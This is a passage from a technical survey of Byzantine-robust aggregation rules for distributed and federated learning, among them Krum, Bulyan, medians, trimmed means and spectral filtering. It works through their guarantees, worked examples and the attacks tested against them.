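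Krum also wastes most of the honest workers' computation. Averaging 90 honest updates would reduce their noise, but Krum's output is as noisy as a single update. Multi-Krum therefore selects m updates and averages them. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a version in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats until it has m updates. This requires n − m to exceed 2f + 2 and multiplies the computation by m. They also suggested scoring the updates only once and averaging the m with the lowest scores, but could not yet prove that this was resilient. Bareilles and colleagues later analysed this simpler version.

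In the seven-worker example, scoring once with m = 5 selects the five honest updates and returns their average, exactly 1.0. If the two Byzantine workers send 1.3 instead of −20, their updates are among the five selected, but the average is 1.18, an error of 0.18 compared with 0.3 for Krum.

Experiments also favour Multi-Krum. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a small network on MNIST with 20 workers. When all the workers were honest, Multi-Krum (in its repeated form) did as well as averaging, while Krum was among the slowest rules to converge. When six workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, Krum again did worse than Multi-Krum, though the gaps were small. This was a mild test, because random noise of that size is easy to detect. Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum, and the federated-learning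 framework Flower includes it as a built-in option.

### A large error in one coordinate

Krum accepts or rejects each update as a whole. Xie and colleagues point out that this fails if the false values are spread over different workers, for instance by faults in the network. Suppose 20 workers each send a vector of 20 numbers, and a fault corrupts the first number from the first worker, the second number from the second worker, and so on. Each coordinate then has 19 correct values out of 20, but every vector contains an error, so any rule that returns one of the vectors must return an error.

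A deliberate attacker can exploit the way distance adds up over many coordinates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Two honest updates have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², made up of small differences in all d coordinates. Suppose a Byzantine worker sends the mean of the honest updates but adds an error c to one coordinate. If there are many honest workers, its squared distance from a typical honest update is about

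dσ² + c²

As long as c is below √d · σ, the false update is closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to one another, and Krum will tend to select it. With a million parameters and noise of 0.001 per coordinate, c can be as large as 1, or 1,000 times the normal noise in that coordinate. The attacker can push the same parameter this way in every round.

This is consistent with the convergence proof. Where the noise condition holds, an error of length √dσ is small compared with the whole gradient, so the output still points roughly the right way. But the proof shows only that training will reach a point where the gradient is small, and a neural network's loss has many such points, some of which correspond to useless models. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault therefore argue that convergence alone is too weak a goal. They tested the attack on an MNIST network with about 80,000 parameters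 and a CIFAR-10 network with a million, and found it highly effective against the existing robust rules.

Bulyan adds a check on each coordinate to catch extreme values that Krum misses. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, removing each winner, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. A false update with one extreme value may pass the first step because it looks normal as a whole, but the second step leaves that value out of the average because it is far from the median.

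With 11 workers, two of them Byzantine, Bulyan's first step selects seven updates. If both Byzantine updates are among them, the seven values in the attacked coordinate might be −20, −20, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35. The median is 0.9, and the three values nearest to it are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.05. Bulyan returns their average, 0.98.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault prove that Bulyan reduces the attacker's leeway in a single coordinate by a factor of order √d. In the million-parameter example, that would reduce the possible error from about 1 to roughly the ordinary noise of 0.001. In their experiments, Bulyan trained the networks as if only the honest workers had taken part, although it needed larger batches. It still requires on the order of n²d operations.

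But Bulyan places a stricter limit on f than Krum does. It discards 2f updates in the first step and 2f values per coordinate in the second, and its proof requires n to be at least 4f + 3. With 100 workers it tolerates 24 Byzantine ones, half as many as Krum. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that small groups may not meet this requirement. Ten hospitals, for example, could tolerate one malicious member with Bulyan and three with Krum. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that Bulyan also doesn't stop an attacker who shifts many coordinates slightly, within the spread of honest values.

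Bulyan also discards many honest updates. A later variant, multi-Bulyan, uses more of them. According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), it progresses at (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging (90% with 100 workers and f = 10), and the server's computation grows only linearly with d.

### How close Krum comes to the honest mean

(α, f)-resilience describes the direction of the expected output, whereas (f, κ)-robustness limits the output's distance from the honest mean. Allouah and colleagues proved such a limit for a slightly adapted Krum, which leaves out the f farthest updates from each score instead of f + 1. With one more neighbour in each score, the rule works whenever f is below n/2. Their coefficient is

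κ = 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

The proof uses no probability and holds for any vectors, so it requires neither identically distributed updates nor small noise. An honest update's summed squared distance to the honest group is, on average, twice the group's size times the group's variance, so the winner's score can be no higher than that. Of the updates counted in the winner's score, which include its own, at least n − 2f belong to the honest group, and this keeps the winner near the group's mean. The proof does not make large models safe, however, because with noisy gradients the variance is about dσ² and the permitted error grows with it.

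With 100 workers and f = 10, κ is 6.75, far above the floor of 0.125 that applies to every rule. The coefficient never falls below 6, however few Byzantine workers there are. Part of the gap is real: a single update usually lies some distance from the mean even if everyone is honest. The rest might come from a loose proof, and Bareilles and colleagues set out to measure it in their 2026 paper on Multi-Krum. They replaced the 6 with (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83, and found a stronger lower limit. For an even number of workers, Krum's smallest valid coefficient, κ*, is at least

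(n − 2) / (n − 2f + 2)

The result comes from splitting the workers almost evenly. If 49 of 100 workers send 1 and 51 send 0, Krum returns 0 because slightly more workers agree on it. But the 90 honest workers may be the 49 that sent 1 and 41 of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.54 and their variance 0.25, so Krum's squared error is 1.2 times the variance.

Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that the version of Multi-Krum that scores once is (f, κ)-robust. When it averages m updates, its κ* is at most the smaller of Krum's new upper bound and

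(n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )²

The second expression falls as m grows, so the guarantee is best at the largest allowed value, m = n − f. For small m, the guarantee is no better than Krum's. With 100 workers and f = 10, it improves on Krum's only when the server averages at least 39 updates.

| 100 workers, f = 10 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
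| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from an attack that makes honest updates look like outliers. Of 90 honest workers, ten send −1 and 80 send 0, while ten Byzantine workers send a value just under 1. The false updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps them and discards the −1s. The squared error is then about half the variance of the honest updates.

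The limit on the final training error is proportional to κ, so Multi-Krum's smaller upper bound on κ gives a better guarantee for the finished model. The exact value of κ is still unknown for both rules, and their possible ranges overlap, so Multi-Krum's true coefficient may not be smaller than Krum's.

### What the server needs

The server needs no training examples to run Krum or its variants, not even a small trusted dataset. It does not have to know who sent an update or whether the sender took part before, so the rules can be used with phones that each take part only once. It also does not have to control the code on the workers.

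Krum requires the server to have access to each update separately. The distances between updates cannot be computed from their sum alone, so a server that uses secure aggregation cannot compute the scores without an additional protocol. An ordinary server running Krum can read each client's update, including whatever it reveals about the client's data.

The operator must also supply f, which determines how many neighbours each score covers, and in practice has to guess its value.

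## Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median

The operator must set f before Krum can score an update. A median does not need this setting, because a sorted list has a middle no matter how many of its entries are false. Three aggregation rules extend this idea from single numbers to vectors.

The coordinate-wise median handles each of the d coordinates separately. The server sorts the n values it received for a coordinate and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even.

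The trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time. The server discards the largest fraction β of the values and the smallest fraction β, then averages the rest. With β = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and with the most trimming possible it is the median.

The geometric median treats the updates as points in space. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

z = the point that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

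In the earlier example, the seven workers' values in order are −20, −20, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35. The median and the geometric median are both the fourth value, 0.9. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end averages 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives about 0.867. All three results are close to the honest mean of 1.0, and none of them changes if the Byzantine workers send −200 instead.

Whatever values the two Byzantine workers send, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.05 and the trimmed mean between about 0.87 and 1.13. When both sent 1.3, Krum selected that value, whereas the median of the same seven numbers is 1.05 and the trimmed mean is 1.12.

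### From one coordinate to many

With a single coordinate, the distance between two updates is the difference between two numbers. If z moves slightly to the right, it gets farther from every value on its left and closer, by the same amount, to every value on its right. The total distance is therefore smallest when z has the same number of values on each side, which makes it the median.

With more than one coordinate, the coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of absolute differences across all coordinates (the ℓ1 norm), while the geometric median minimises the sum of straight-line distances (the ℓ2 norm). *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) approximates both with one formula by changing the norm.

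The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can be far apart. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), perhaps because each has typed a word that the other two have not. Every coordinate contains two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model learns nothing. By symmetry, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

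In the network fault described earlier, each of 20 workers sends a vector of 20 numbers, and a different coordinate is corrupted in each vector. If the correct values are all 0 and every corrupted value is 1,000, the coordinate-wise median removes all the errors, because 19 of the 20 values in each coordinate are correct. The geometric median is 50 in every coordinate, which is again the plain average, because it tolerates false vectors only while they are a minority, and here all 20 vectors contain an error.

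In both examples, each vector has a single non-zero entry. The coordinate-wise median gives the better answer if those entries are errors, and the geometric median does if they are real information, but a server that has access only to the updates cannot determine which they are.

### Computing the geometric median

In general there is no formula for the geometric median, so the server has to approach it in steps. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a version of an algorithm that Weiszfeld published in 1937. The server starts from some point z and repeats two calculations:

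wᵢ = aᵢ / max(ν, ‖z − xᵢ‖)

new z = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here aᵢ is proportional to the client's number of training examples, as in federated averaging. Each pass takes a weighted average in which an update ten times as far from z gets a tenth of the weight. A Byzantine worker therefore cannot increase its pull on z by sending a more distant vector. The constant ν, which Pillutla and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶, prevents division by almost zero when z is very close to an update.

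Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes gave a good solution and used three in their experiments, but the result depends on the starting point. In the seven-worker example, a server that starts from the plain average of −5 moves to −1.90, then −0.27, then 0.45, which is only halfway from zero to the median. If the Byzantine workers send −200, three passes end at about −4.0, and more extreme values would move the result farther. A fixed number of passes from the average lacks the bounded error of the exact geometric median, because the average already includes the Byzantine values. If the server starts from 0, meaning no change to the model, one pass gives 0.56 when the Byzantine workers send −20 and 0.57 when they send −200.

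*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) shows that the error of an approximate geometric median can grow with the length of the longest input vector, so in its method the server discards very long vectors before computing the median.

For the exact geometric median, suppose the Byzantine clients hold a share θ of the total weight, with θ below one half. The distance from the output to any chosen point, such as the best possible model, is then at most

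2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. The factor is 2.25 for θ = 0.1 and 6 for θ = 0.4. Since the limit of one half applies to weight and not to the number of clients, a client that overstates how many examples it has gains influence.

Pillutla and colleagues' method, Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), combines the models that clients return after local training, whereas most other work applies robust rules to gradients. They tested it on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on Shakespeare's plays, with each of 628 roles as a client. Some clients trained on corrupted data, such as photographic negatives or reversed text. RFA was more accurate than federated averaging for a linear model, but there was little difference for two neural networks. In a harsher test, the corrupted clients chose updates that reversed the direction of the average.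 RFA still converged, while federated averaging diverged in all but one of the cases with corrupted clients. Researchers still use the geometric median. *FedReFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning models across clients, computes it with Weiszfeld's algorithm.

### How the error depends on the data

A rule that ignores the workers and always returns zero is perfectly robust and perfectly useless. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore asked how accurate a robust method can be with a given amount of data. In their setting each of n workers holds m examples from the same distribution and computes its gradient over all of them in every round. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, they bound the distance between the trained model and the best one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, the bounds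 are

trimmed mean: (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm)

coordinate-wise median: (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m

They also prove that no algorithm can achieve an error of lower order than (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm). The trimmed mean reaches this limit if β is not much larger than f/n. The median reaches it if m is at least about as large as n, since 1/m is then at most about 1/√(nm).

The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error of an average over all nm examples, which remains even if everyone is honest.

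The term (f/n)/√m is the error that the Byzantine workers add. An honest worker's gradient typically lies about 1/√m from the true one, so the honest values are spread over about that distance. In the seven-worker example, two false low values moved the median from the third honest value to the second. In general, f false values on one side move the median by f/2 places, and a small shift in rank changes its value by roughly the same fraction of the spread. With the trimmed mean, at most f Byzantine values survive the trimming, and each lies within the range of the honest values, so each can add only a limited error. Adding workers does not reduce this term if the Byzantine share stays the same. The lower bound has a similar origin, because Byzantine workers can make data with one mean look like data with a slightly different mean, and the server cannot determine which is true.

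The extra 1/m arises because the median and mean differ when gradients are skewed, meaning their distribution has a longer tail on one side. Averaging over m examples brings the distribution of each worker's gradient closer to normal, and in a normal distribution the median and mean are equal. The remaining gap between them is about 1/√m times the spread, and the spread is itself about 1/√m, so the gap is about 1/m. Adding workers helps the server estimate the median more precisely but does not shrink this gap.

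The table gives the terms when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. It leaves out the constants, so it shows how the terms compare but not the actual errors.

| Workers n | Examples each m | (f/n)/√m | 1/√(nm) | 1/m | Trimmed mean, total | Median, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

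Skewness adds 50% to the median's error with 100 examples per worker, but only 5% with 10,000. If each worker has 100 examples, using 10,000 workers instead of 100 reduces only the sampling error, and the median's total error is then almost twice the trimmed mean's.

### The conditions behind the rates

Both proofs require smooth losses, whose gradients do not change abruptly as the parameters change. The proof for the median also requires the gradients of individual examples to have bounded variance and bounded skewness, which Yin and colleagues measure by the average cubed deviation from the mean relative to the standard deviation. The proof for the trimmed mean requires a stronger condition, that the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially with its size in every coordinate. This proof uses the most extreme honest value to bound the Byzantine values that survive trimming,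 so no honest value may lie too far from the mean. Heavy-tailed gradients can therefore satisfy the conditions for the median but not those for the trimmed mean.

For convex losses that are not strongly convex, the same expressions bound the excess loss. For non-convex losses, including those of smooth neural networks, they bound the length of the smallest gradient reached during training, but the model at that point may still be poor. The errors also grow with d. The median's proof requires more than four times as many workers as parameters, so the proof does not cover large networks.

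Yin and colleagues tested both rules on the MNIST digits. Their Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y and computed real gradients from the false labels, so they sent no extreme values.

| Model and workers | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 Byzantine | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
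| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

On the simple model, both rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. On the network, accuracy stayed 3.6 points below the result without an attack when using the trimmed mean, and 6.9 points below when using the median. These attackers were not trying to defeat the rules. The results show that even mislabelled data can spoil an average, but they don't measure how well the rules resist deliberate attempts to defeat them.

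The median can also reduce communication to a single round. Each worker trains a model to completion on its own data, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. Yin and colleagues prove the same error rate for this method as for their median-based training, but only for quadratic losses. In an experiment where ten workers trained logistic regression models, one of them on random labels, the median of the models was 89.0% accurate and their average 83.7%.

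### Averaging in groups before taking the median

Median-type rules lose much of the noise reduction that averaging provides. Chen and colleagues recover some of it with an approach statisticians call median of means. They divide the workers into k groups, average the gradients within each group, and take the geometric median of the k averages. With k = 1 the result is the plain average, and with k equal to the number of workers it is the geometric median of the individual gradients.

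One Byzantine worker can ruin its group's average, so f of them can ruin f groups. Most groups must stay clean, so the proof requires the number of groups, k, to exceed 2f by a fixed percentage, which can be small. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the server could form 25 groups of four. At least 15 groups are then clean, and their averages have half the noise of a single update. With 20 groups, the ten Byzantine workers could ruin half of them, and the guarantee would fail. If nearly half the workers are Byzantine, each group can contain only one worker, and averaging no longer reduces the noise.

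For strongly convex losses, the error is of order √(df/(nm)), which is √f times the error without an attack. With 100 workers, 100 examples each and f = 10, and leaving out d as in the rates above, this is 0.032, compared with 0.02 for the trimmed mean. This bound is larger because it depends on √(f/n), which is 0.32, while the trimmed mean's depends on f/n, which is 0.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the factor √f may come from their proof rather than the problem itself.

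The guarantee requires gradients with exponentially falling tails and more than a constant times d examples in each group. Because each group pools its workers' data, a single worker may hold far fewer examples than one-round training would require. Training converges in a number of rounds proportional to log(nm), even if the attacker takes over a different set of f workers in every round.

### Failure without an attacker

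The 1/m term becomes a serious problem when workers compute gradients from only a few examples. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that on some simple convex problems, ordinary averaging converges to the best model but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not. The three rules fail with any number of workers, even if all are honest and draw their data from the same distribution.

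Their simplest case has an odd number of workers, each of which sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. The median can also miss the mean when the distribution has only one peak. In another case, the values are never below 1 and have a long upper tail, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. As the number of workers grows, the median of the values they send approaches about 1.26 rather than 1.5.

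A rare class in the training data has the same effect. Suppose 100 honest workers each look at one example, and one parameter matters only for recognising a class that makes up 10% of the data. The gradient for this parameter is 10 on a rare example and 0 on any other, so the true gradient is 1. If ten workers draw a rare example, the server receives ten 10s and ninety 0s. Their average is 1, but their median is 0, and for this one coordinate so are the geometric median and Krum's output. The parameter does not move, so the model does not learn the class. A median would move it only when at least half the workers drew a rare example in the same round.

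The trimmed mean depends on how much the server trims. If it drops two values at each end, eight of the 10s remain among 96 values and the result is 0.83. Dropping five at each end gives 0.56, and dropping ten gives 0.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. As in the argument for the floor under κ, the ninety 0s may be the honest group, so any (10, κ)-robust rule must return 0. But an operator who expects only two attackers can reduce the loss by using a trimmed mean that removes fewer values, whereas the median always trims as much as possible.

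Giving each worker enough examples solves the problem. If each worker averages over six examples, 53% of workers see no rare example, so with many workers the median remains 0. With seven examples the share falls to 48%, and the median jumps to 10/7 (about 1.43), which is too high. With 100 examples per worker, the median is 1.0. Averaging within groups of ten workers has the same effect as giving each worker ten examples, but 100 workers then form only ten groups, which can tolerate at most four attackers.

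Karimireddy and colleagues observed the failure on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each used one example per step. With the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%, but its result depends on the trimming level, as the calculation above shows. Karimireddy and colleagues think that median-type rules may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal. They advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks, where a few examples often produce very large gradients.

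### Access and settings

Like Krum, all these rules need each worker's separate update but no training examples, trusted dataset or record of earlier rounds. Each Weiszfeld pass is a weighted average, which Pillutla and colleagues use to hide individual models from the server, but they have to assume that even corrupted clients follow the aggregation steps. The rules need less computation than Krum because the server's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers rather than its square.

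The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median don't need an estimate of f, although their guarantees still require an honest majority. Median of means needs an upper bound on f to choose the number of groups. The trimmed mean needs a trimming level of at least f/n, because a lower level can leave corrupted values in the average. In the seven-worker example, a server that drops only one value at each end keeps one −20 and returns −3.27. Setting the level too high increases the error bound and discards more rare but honest values.

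The median also needs enough data at each worker. The number of examples per worker, m, must be at least as large as the number of workers, n. Ten hospitals with thousands of records each meet this condition, but phones may not. With 1,000 clients and 160 examples each, about the median number per writer in the handwriting test by Pillutla and colleagues, the skewness term 1/m is 2.5 times the sampling error. All these rates assume that the honest workers' examples come from one distribution, as does the original proof for Krum.

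## Spectral filtering of examples and of updates

The error rates for the median and the trimmed mean left out the number of parameters, d, which matters a great deal for large models. Suppose that the honest updates in each coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently of the other coordinates, and that 10% of the workers are Byzantine and send the honest mean plus σ in every coordinate. None of these values looks unusual, but they move the median in each coordinate to about the 56th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.14σ above the honest mean. The squared errors add across coordinates, so the total error is 0.14σ√d, or 140σ for a model with a million parameters.

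False values can do more harm when the honest values are less regular. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, point out that if the honest values in each coordinate have variance at most σ² but may otherwise follow any distribution, a fraction ε of false values can shift a coordinate by about √ε · σ. Over all d coordinates, the error is then of order √(εd) · σ. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, give the same lower bound for the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

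Distances between updates do not reveal the attack in the example, because the false updates are √d · σ, or 1,000σ, from the honest mean, about as far as the honest updates are. But the false updates all deviate in the same direction, along the diagonal on which every coordinate increases equally. Honest deviations mostly cancel along that diagonal, where their standard deviation is only σ, so the false updates are 1,000 standard deviations from the honest mean in that direction.

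Spectral filtering searches for such directions. The error of an older estimator, the Tukey median, does not grow with d, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in d. In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and four co-authors published one of the first practical alternatives, and most later filters follow their approach.

### Why a shift of the mean raises the variance

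Take any line through the honest mean, and suppose that a fraction ε of the points are corrupted and lie, on average, a distance D along it. They move the overall mean by s = εD. The variance along the line is then at least

(1 − ε) · (honest variance) + ε(1 − ε)D²

Since D = s/ε, the second term equals (1 − ε)s²/ε. With 10% corrupted points, moving the mean by one honest standard deviation adds nine times the honest variance. The attacker cannot avoid this by spreading the corrupted points out, which only adds more variance. So if the variance is at most ξ in every direction, the shift can be no larger than

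s ≤ √( εξ / (1 − ε) )

and d does not appear in the limit.

The filter reduces the influence of outlying points until the variance is this low. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, every point starts with the same weight, and the server repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean and the covariance matrix, a d × d table that records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of that matrix. If the variance along it is at most ξ, return the mean and stop.
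3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − (its score / the largest score).

In a two-dimensional example of one pass, eight honest points, two at each corner of a square, have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in every direction. Adding two corrupted points at (3, 3) moves the mean to (0.6, 0.6). The variance is now 2.24 along either axis but 3.68 along the rising diagonal, so the filter scores the points along that diagonal.

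| Points (two at each position) | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), corrupted | 11.52 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 5.12 | 0.56 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 0.32 | 0.97 |

The new mean is (0.12, 0.12) and the largest remaining variance is 1.10. With ξ = 1.5, the filter stops there. The honest points at (−1, −1) lost almost half their weight because the corrupted points had pulled the mean away from them. But the pass removed more total weight from the corrupted points (2) than from the honest ones (1.19). This happens whenever the corrupted points account for more than half of the total score, and the proofs set ξ high enough to ensure it.

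According to Choudhary and colleagues, earlier work suggests thresholds between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times the largest honest variance, well above 1.5. With either value, the filter would keep the two corrupted points, and the mean would stay at (0.6, 0.6), 0.85 honest standard deviations from the truth. The filter may miss corrupted points, but it guarantees that the ones it keeps cannot move the mean far.

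### Filtering single examples

A trainer who holds the data can apply the filter to training examples. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) first trains a model on all the data, including any poison, then computes the gradient of the loss on each example at the finished parameters. Poisoned examples can have had a large effect on those parameters as a group only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, which the filter detects. The trainer deletes high-scoring examples, trains again, and repeats until the filter deletes nothing.

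In SEVER, the filter draws a random cut-off between zero and the largest score and deletes every example that scores at or above it. An example's chance of deletion therefore equals the share of weight it would lose in the version above. The trainer could also filter the gradients at every training step, but Diakonikolas and colleagues found that few of these filtering passes removed anything, and each takes more computation than a training step.

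SEVER's guarantee assumes that, at all parameter values, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the true gradient. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then ends at a point where the true gradient has a length of order σ√ε, plus the training method's own error. This implies a loss close to the minimum only when the loss is convex.

Although the error does not depend on d, Diakonikolas and colleagues need a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε to show that their conditions are likely to hold.

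SEVER was tested on the Enron spam data against the poisoning method of Koh and colleagues, which had broken ordinary data sanitization. Test error on clean data was 3%. With 1% poison, no attack raised SEVER's test error above 7.3%, while the worst errors of the alternatives ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. One alternative removed the gradients farthest from the mean gradient. It used the same information as SEVER but measured total distance instead of distance along one direction.

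With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%, though its error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks. In the other six, the first model classified some poisoned e-mails correctly, so their gradient was zero and the filter missed them. The retrained model misclassified these e-mails, which made them detectable, only after SEVER had deleted other poisoned e-mails. A third round of filtering brought the error down to at most 7.4% in all six.

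On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% outliers, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without outliers. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they deleted good examples, which increased the outliers' share of the data.

The spam set had 4,137 training e-mails and 5,116 features, far fewer examples than the theory requires, so the good results there are experimental and not guaranteed by the proof. Diakonikolas and colleagues also warn that clean data often vary widely in a few directions. A threshold high enough to tolerate that variation makes it easier for an attacker to evade the filter.

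### One update per client

A federated server has no gradients of single examples, but it can run the same algorithm on one update per client. Zhu and colleagues analysed this for n clients with m examples each, of whom a fraction ε = f/n are malicious. They assume only that the gradient of a single example has a bounded variance in every direction. For strongly convex losses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the trained model is then

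filter: √( ε/m + d/(nm) )

median or trimmed mean: at least √( εd/m )

No method can achieve an error of lower order than the filter's. Yin and colleagues' rates for the median look better, partly because they assume limited skewness and partly because they measure noise by its total over all coordinates, which can hide a factor of √d. A filter tuned to achieve the optimal order has not been proven to tolerate nearly half the clients being malicious. Zhu and colleagues prove this tolerance for another choice of threshold, but with d² in place of d.

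As in SEVER, the filter's first term does not depend on d, but its second term does and dominates when there are few clients. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, 100 examples per client, and a million parameters, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 10. The corresponding figure for the median is 32.

The reason is that 100 points cannot fill a space with a million dimensions. If σ is now the noise per coordinate in an honest update, that noise has a length of about 1,000σ, and the noise vectors of different clients are almost perpendicular to one another. Along the direction of one client's own noise, that client alone contributes a variance of 1,000² / 100, or 10,000σ². A threshold of a few times σ² would therefore flag every honest client. Zhu and colleagues multiply the threshold by roughly 1 + d/f, which is about 100,000 here, and the permitted shift becomes

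√( ε · (1 + d/f) ) · σ = √( ε + d/n ) · σ ≈ 100σ

That equals the chance error in a plain average of 100 honest updates. No rule could be expected to do much better in a single round, but a malicious group can disguise a deliberate shift as chance error of this size. The filter's advantage over the median shrinks to a factor of about √f, which is roughly three with ten malicious clients and no advantage with one.

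An update also blends a client's good and bad examples. Suppose that 1% of all training examples are poisoned and scattered at random among clients with 100 examples each. A trainer running SEVER on the pooled data then faces 1% bad gradients, while a federated server receives contaminated updates from about 63% of its clients. If the poison pushes most updates the same way, they shift together, and the variance increases little in any direction. When the filter does down-weight a client, it also down-weights that client's good examples.

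The server must also know how much honest updates vary. Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating this from a small clean sample, which an ordinary federated server does not have. Zhu and colleagues set the value by hand and made it ten times higher for one backdoor attack, which started from a trained model.

Their tests used MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The filter and a related method called No-Regret did well against every attack, while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the other rules each failed against at least one.

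The filter, like Krum, needs each update separately, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, though they also claim that their protocol combines naturally with secure aggregation and so protects clients from a curious server. One variant groups the clients, as in median of means, and filters the group averages, so the server could in principle learn only one sum per group. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, this variant uses slightly more than 20 groups, so each sum would cover fewer than five clients on average. The grouped variants have a better theoretical rate than the plain filter but did worse in the tests.

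### Filtering in blocks

The covariance matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Finding its leading eigenvector exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. A million parameters would take a million times as long, or nearly five years per pass, and the number of passes can grow with the number of malicious clients. Against one older attack, the filter removed the false updates one at a time, which slowed training so much that Choudhary and colleagues did not run it to the end.

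To reduce computation, Zhu and colleagues cut each update into blocks of 1,000 coordinates, filtered each block separately and joined the results. An attacker can then shift the result in every block. By the earlier formula, with ξ = √20 · σ² and 10% malicious clients, the shift in one block can be up to 0.7σ. A million parameters make 1,000 blocks, and their squared errors add, so the total error can reach 0.7σ × √1,000, or 22σ. The error grows with √d, as it does for the median, which is equivalent to using blocks of one coordinate.

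Choudhary and colleagues built the HIDRA attack to exploit this weakness. In each block, the malicious clients find the direction of the honest mean and send a value in the opposite direction, as far out as they can without raising the variance above ξ, so the filter removes nothing. This pulls the mean towards zero in every block, which leaves the model with little to learn from.

Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA in the same kind of set-up as Zhu and colleagues, with 20 malicious clients among 100. The measured errors closely matched the predicted growth with √d. When the attacker knew all the honest updates, accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 percentage points on the clothing pictures, and by 62 on CIFAR-10, where earlier attacks had lowered it by less than 5. When the attacker knew only what its own clients would honestly have sent, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points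 respectively. With full knowledge, five malicious clients were enough to lower accuracy on the clothing pictures by 74 points. Choudhary and colleagues did not design HIDRA to be stealthy, and they expect that a defence built against it could recognise its pattern.

They argue that the computing problem is fundamental, since for some inputs a fast filter of this kind would also provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. But they note that approximate methods find this direction in time of order n²d, for n clients and d parameters. For 100 clients and their MNIST network of 320,000 parameters, that is about 3 billion operations, compared with 3 × 10¹⁶ for the exact method. With so few clients, a server could therefore filter whole updates. This would avoid the attack on blocks, but the filter's threshold would still have to be high enough to allow for the noise in honest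 updates from 100 clients in 320,000 dimensions.

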